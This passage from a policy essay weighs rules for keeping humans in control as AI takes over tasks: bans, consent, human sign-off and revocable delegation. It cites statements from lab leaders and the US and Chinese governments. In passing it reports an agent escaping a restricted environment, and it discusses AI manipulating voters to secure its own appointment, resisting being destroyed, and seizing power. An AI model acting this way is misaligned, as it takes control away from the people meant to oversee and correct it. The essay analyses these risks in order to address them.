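The distinction is sensible, but a long series of tasks can add up to government. Suppose a city lets AI drive its ambulances, which is plainly a task. Next the AI decides which ambulance answers which call, so when two people collapse at once, it decides who waits. Then it decides how many ambulances to station in each district, and the poorer districts wait longer because their roads are slower. At every stage the AI is only trying to save as many lives as possible. But by the last stage it is also deciding how the city weighs total lives saved against equal treatment, which is normally a question for elected politicians.

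Amodei could answer that politicians should set that balance and the AI should work within it. This would still be delegation, provided the politicians understood the choice well enough to make it.

His earlier remarks fall on both sides of the line. Mills reports that in February 2026 he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases, which might mean ambulance drivers or the whole emergency service. In a 2024 essay he described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Most people would call that governing, though he offered it as one possibility and said the systems could derive their judgements from human values. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions than AI would. The Straits Times notes that his reply to Axios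 didn't address the earlier remarks.

Anthropic has dealt with permanent transfers of power more directly in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its AI to behave. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust in them grows. It considers giving them high-stakes power that people couldn't take back a much larger step, which calls for extreme caution and which it wants to avoid for now wherever possible. It recognises that people might take this step by accident, as the city council did when it let its human planners retire. Anthropic leaves the question of chosen successors open, because it wants to avoid the step only "for now".

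OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, proposing limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Labs would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman didn't say where that limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

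Their reason for limits is that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This reasoning resembles Sparrow's view that people can't be free under a friendly superintelligence, and it would rule out most chosen successors, however kind.

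Merging is a problem for the proposal, though, because Altman and Brockman would loosen the limits as human abilities grew. If people with implants counted, every improvement in the implants would permit a more powerful AI. If only 1% of people had implants, the labs could meet a limit based on that 1% and still build an AI far beyond everybody else's understanding.

Altman and Brockman also write that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control. These two aims can conflict, since the AI that Heitzig and Potham describe, which is designed to increase human power, would probably stop people from destroying it.

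The two companies may disagree less than their leaders' language suggests. Altman has also called a gradual handover of society "a terrible idea", and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejects a "handover" too. Amodei complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". But OpenAI reports that in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted environment, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models. All these companies still sell systems that take over more and more human work, while preferring to be known for keeping people in charge.

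### What Washington and Beijing said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Xi urged the two countries to keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the most specific promise in a television interview on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the third, neither country should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved.

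These versions would have very different effects. The last would allow AI to pick every target in a war that a president ordered, because a human launched the operation. The version about any military decision would require a human to be involved in choosing each target. Even that wouldn't settle what "involved" means, since an officer who approves a target in two seconds is involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

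In September, the two governments had already put less ambitious commitments in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The texts are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage mentions who should make military decisions.

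Even a vague promise has some value, because each president now has some reason to expect the other to keep a human involved and may be a little less tempted to automate first. But if American officers later suspected that China had let an AI choose its own targets, whether China had broken its promise would depend on which of Bessent's three versions they applied.

### Banning handovers altogether

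A government that wanted to keep humans in charge could ban anyone from handing important decisions to AI. Nobody would then have to judge whether a particular AI was trustworthy, a judgment that may be impossible if the AI is much cleverer than the people assessing it, and no AI could persuade people to grant it an exemption. A ban that both sides trusted would also help two rival governments that each want to hand over power only because the other might.

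But a ban would also forbid delegation that does people a lot of good. Suppose AI drivers would cut a country's road deaths from 1,000 a year to 200. Keeping humans at the wheel would mean 800 more deaths a year, even if AI drivers had no chance of ever taking over anything. Taken literally, a ban might outlaw airbags, because they make a life-or-death decision without human approval.

Any workable ban therefore has to name the decisions it covers. Amodei's distinction, for example, would let people automate driving but not lawmaking. Lawyers would argue over cases like the ambulance example. A legislature could make the ban clearer by replacing the word "governing" with a list of powers, such as starting wars, imprisoning people, levying taxes and changing the constitution. It would still have to decide whether a minister breaks the law by signing whatever her AI drafts.

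### Requiring consent

A consent rule would let people hand over power if they agreed to it. It is the only one of these rules that treats Eastholm, whose people appointed their AI, differently from Westholm, whose AI seized power. Without it, the islanders could legally leave their property to a nephew they dislike but not to an AI they have tested for decades. Anyone who values self-determination has some reason to let people make this choice.

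A traditional reply is John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* that nobody may sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom can't require that people be free to give it up. If Mill was right, self-determination can't justify a referendum that appoints a permanent AI ruler, because the result would end self-determination. The reply is less convincing for people near the end of their lives, who give up very little freedom by deciding what happens after they die.

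An AI might also be able to produce consent. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation shifted a hypothetical ballot by about 21 percentage points. For example, if 40% of a country wanted an AI successor and every voter had one such conversation just before the referendum, an effect of the same size would raise the vote in favour to 61%. Nobody has tested whether the effect would be that large on this question. If it were, the AI would have secured its own appointment, even though the voters had heard the arguments and chosen freely in the ordinary sense.

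Voting twice would help. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 15% of the AI's effect on opinion remained after several months. If the 21 points shrank by the same proportion, support would be back at about 43% by the second vote, and the proposal would fail. But the delay works only if the persuasion stops. If people asked AI for advice every day, they would never spend a year away from its influence, so the second vote wouldn't show what they think without it.

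The rule also has to specify whose consent counts. Otherwise, a company's directors could choose for everyone, and the first people to merge could choose for their descendants.

### Requiring a human signature

The most familiar of these rules requires a person to approve each important decision. The US–China agreement, at least in Bessent's broadest version, is an example. Such a rule gives courts and voters somebody to question, and it gives the person approving the decision a chance to refuse. Even a reviewer who nearly always approves may stop an obviously monstrous order, and a government that needs signatures from hundreds of officials has to worry that some might refuse on grounds of conscience.

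An official's signature doesn't guarantee that she had real authority over a decision. If she simply approves whatever the AI recommends, the law will still treat her as the person who decided. This can be worse than having no reviewer, because the public will blame her for the AI's errors and overlook the company that configured it.

Inspectors could test whether reviewers check what they sign by slipping deliberately bad recommendations into the queue, much as airports add fake weapons to the images that baggage screeners see. In the experiment PsyPost described, people rejected 20% of faulty advice, or 42% when they had a bonus and instant feedback. If two reviewers worked independently, at least one would reject a bad recommendation 36% of the time at the lower rate and 66% at the higher. Giving one reviewer a bonus and instant feedback would therefore help more than adding a second reviewer.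 In practice a second reviewer would add even less, because reviewers tend to miss the same things.

Inspectors could also look at what happens to officials who reject an AI's advice. If a hospital director has to write a report every time she overrides the AI but not when she agrees with it, inspectors will learn little about her opinion from the number of overrides.

Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's broader fear that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Governments could then still require every human signature they require today, but the people signing would be approving things that no human could explain to them.

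### Keeping power revocable

Governments could instead let people delegate whatever they liked, as long as they could take it back. This would allow AI drivers, the ambulance service and loyal advisers. Officials wouldn't have to prove in advance that an AI was good, because they could correct mistakes later. People who don't yet know whether they want AI successors could also try delegating a lot while leaving the permanent decision to others who may know more. Utah's staged pilots rely partly on this approach.

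The right to dismiss an AI is useless without people who can do its work, so a law could require institutions to practise working without it. Suppose a hospital runs without its AI for one day a month and handles a tenth fewer cases on those days. Over a year it loses only about 0.3% of its output. Staffing is the larger expense, because the hospital has to employ and train enough people to take over from the AI, even though it won't need them on most days. The rule would have to bind every hospital, because any that were exempt could charge less and take patients from the others.

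People also have to be willing to use their power to dismiss an AI. A council may never dismiss its planning AI if doing so would delay housing by two years. Practising dismissal regularly shows the disruption it causes while that disruption is still small, and makes deciding to dismiss the AI seem less catastrophic. Who holds the power also matters, because if only the AI's developer can withdraw it, the city becomes dependent on that company instead.

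Some choices can't meet the standard. Surgeons can't restore brain tissue they have replaced, so a strict rule would allow interfaces that can be switched off but forbid gradual replacement, even to treat dementia. It would also stop the islanders from appointing an heir, even though nobody will be left to reverse the choice after the last of them dies. A government could exempt them because their choice binds no one else, but an exemption would be much harder to justify for a country where children are still being born.
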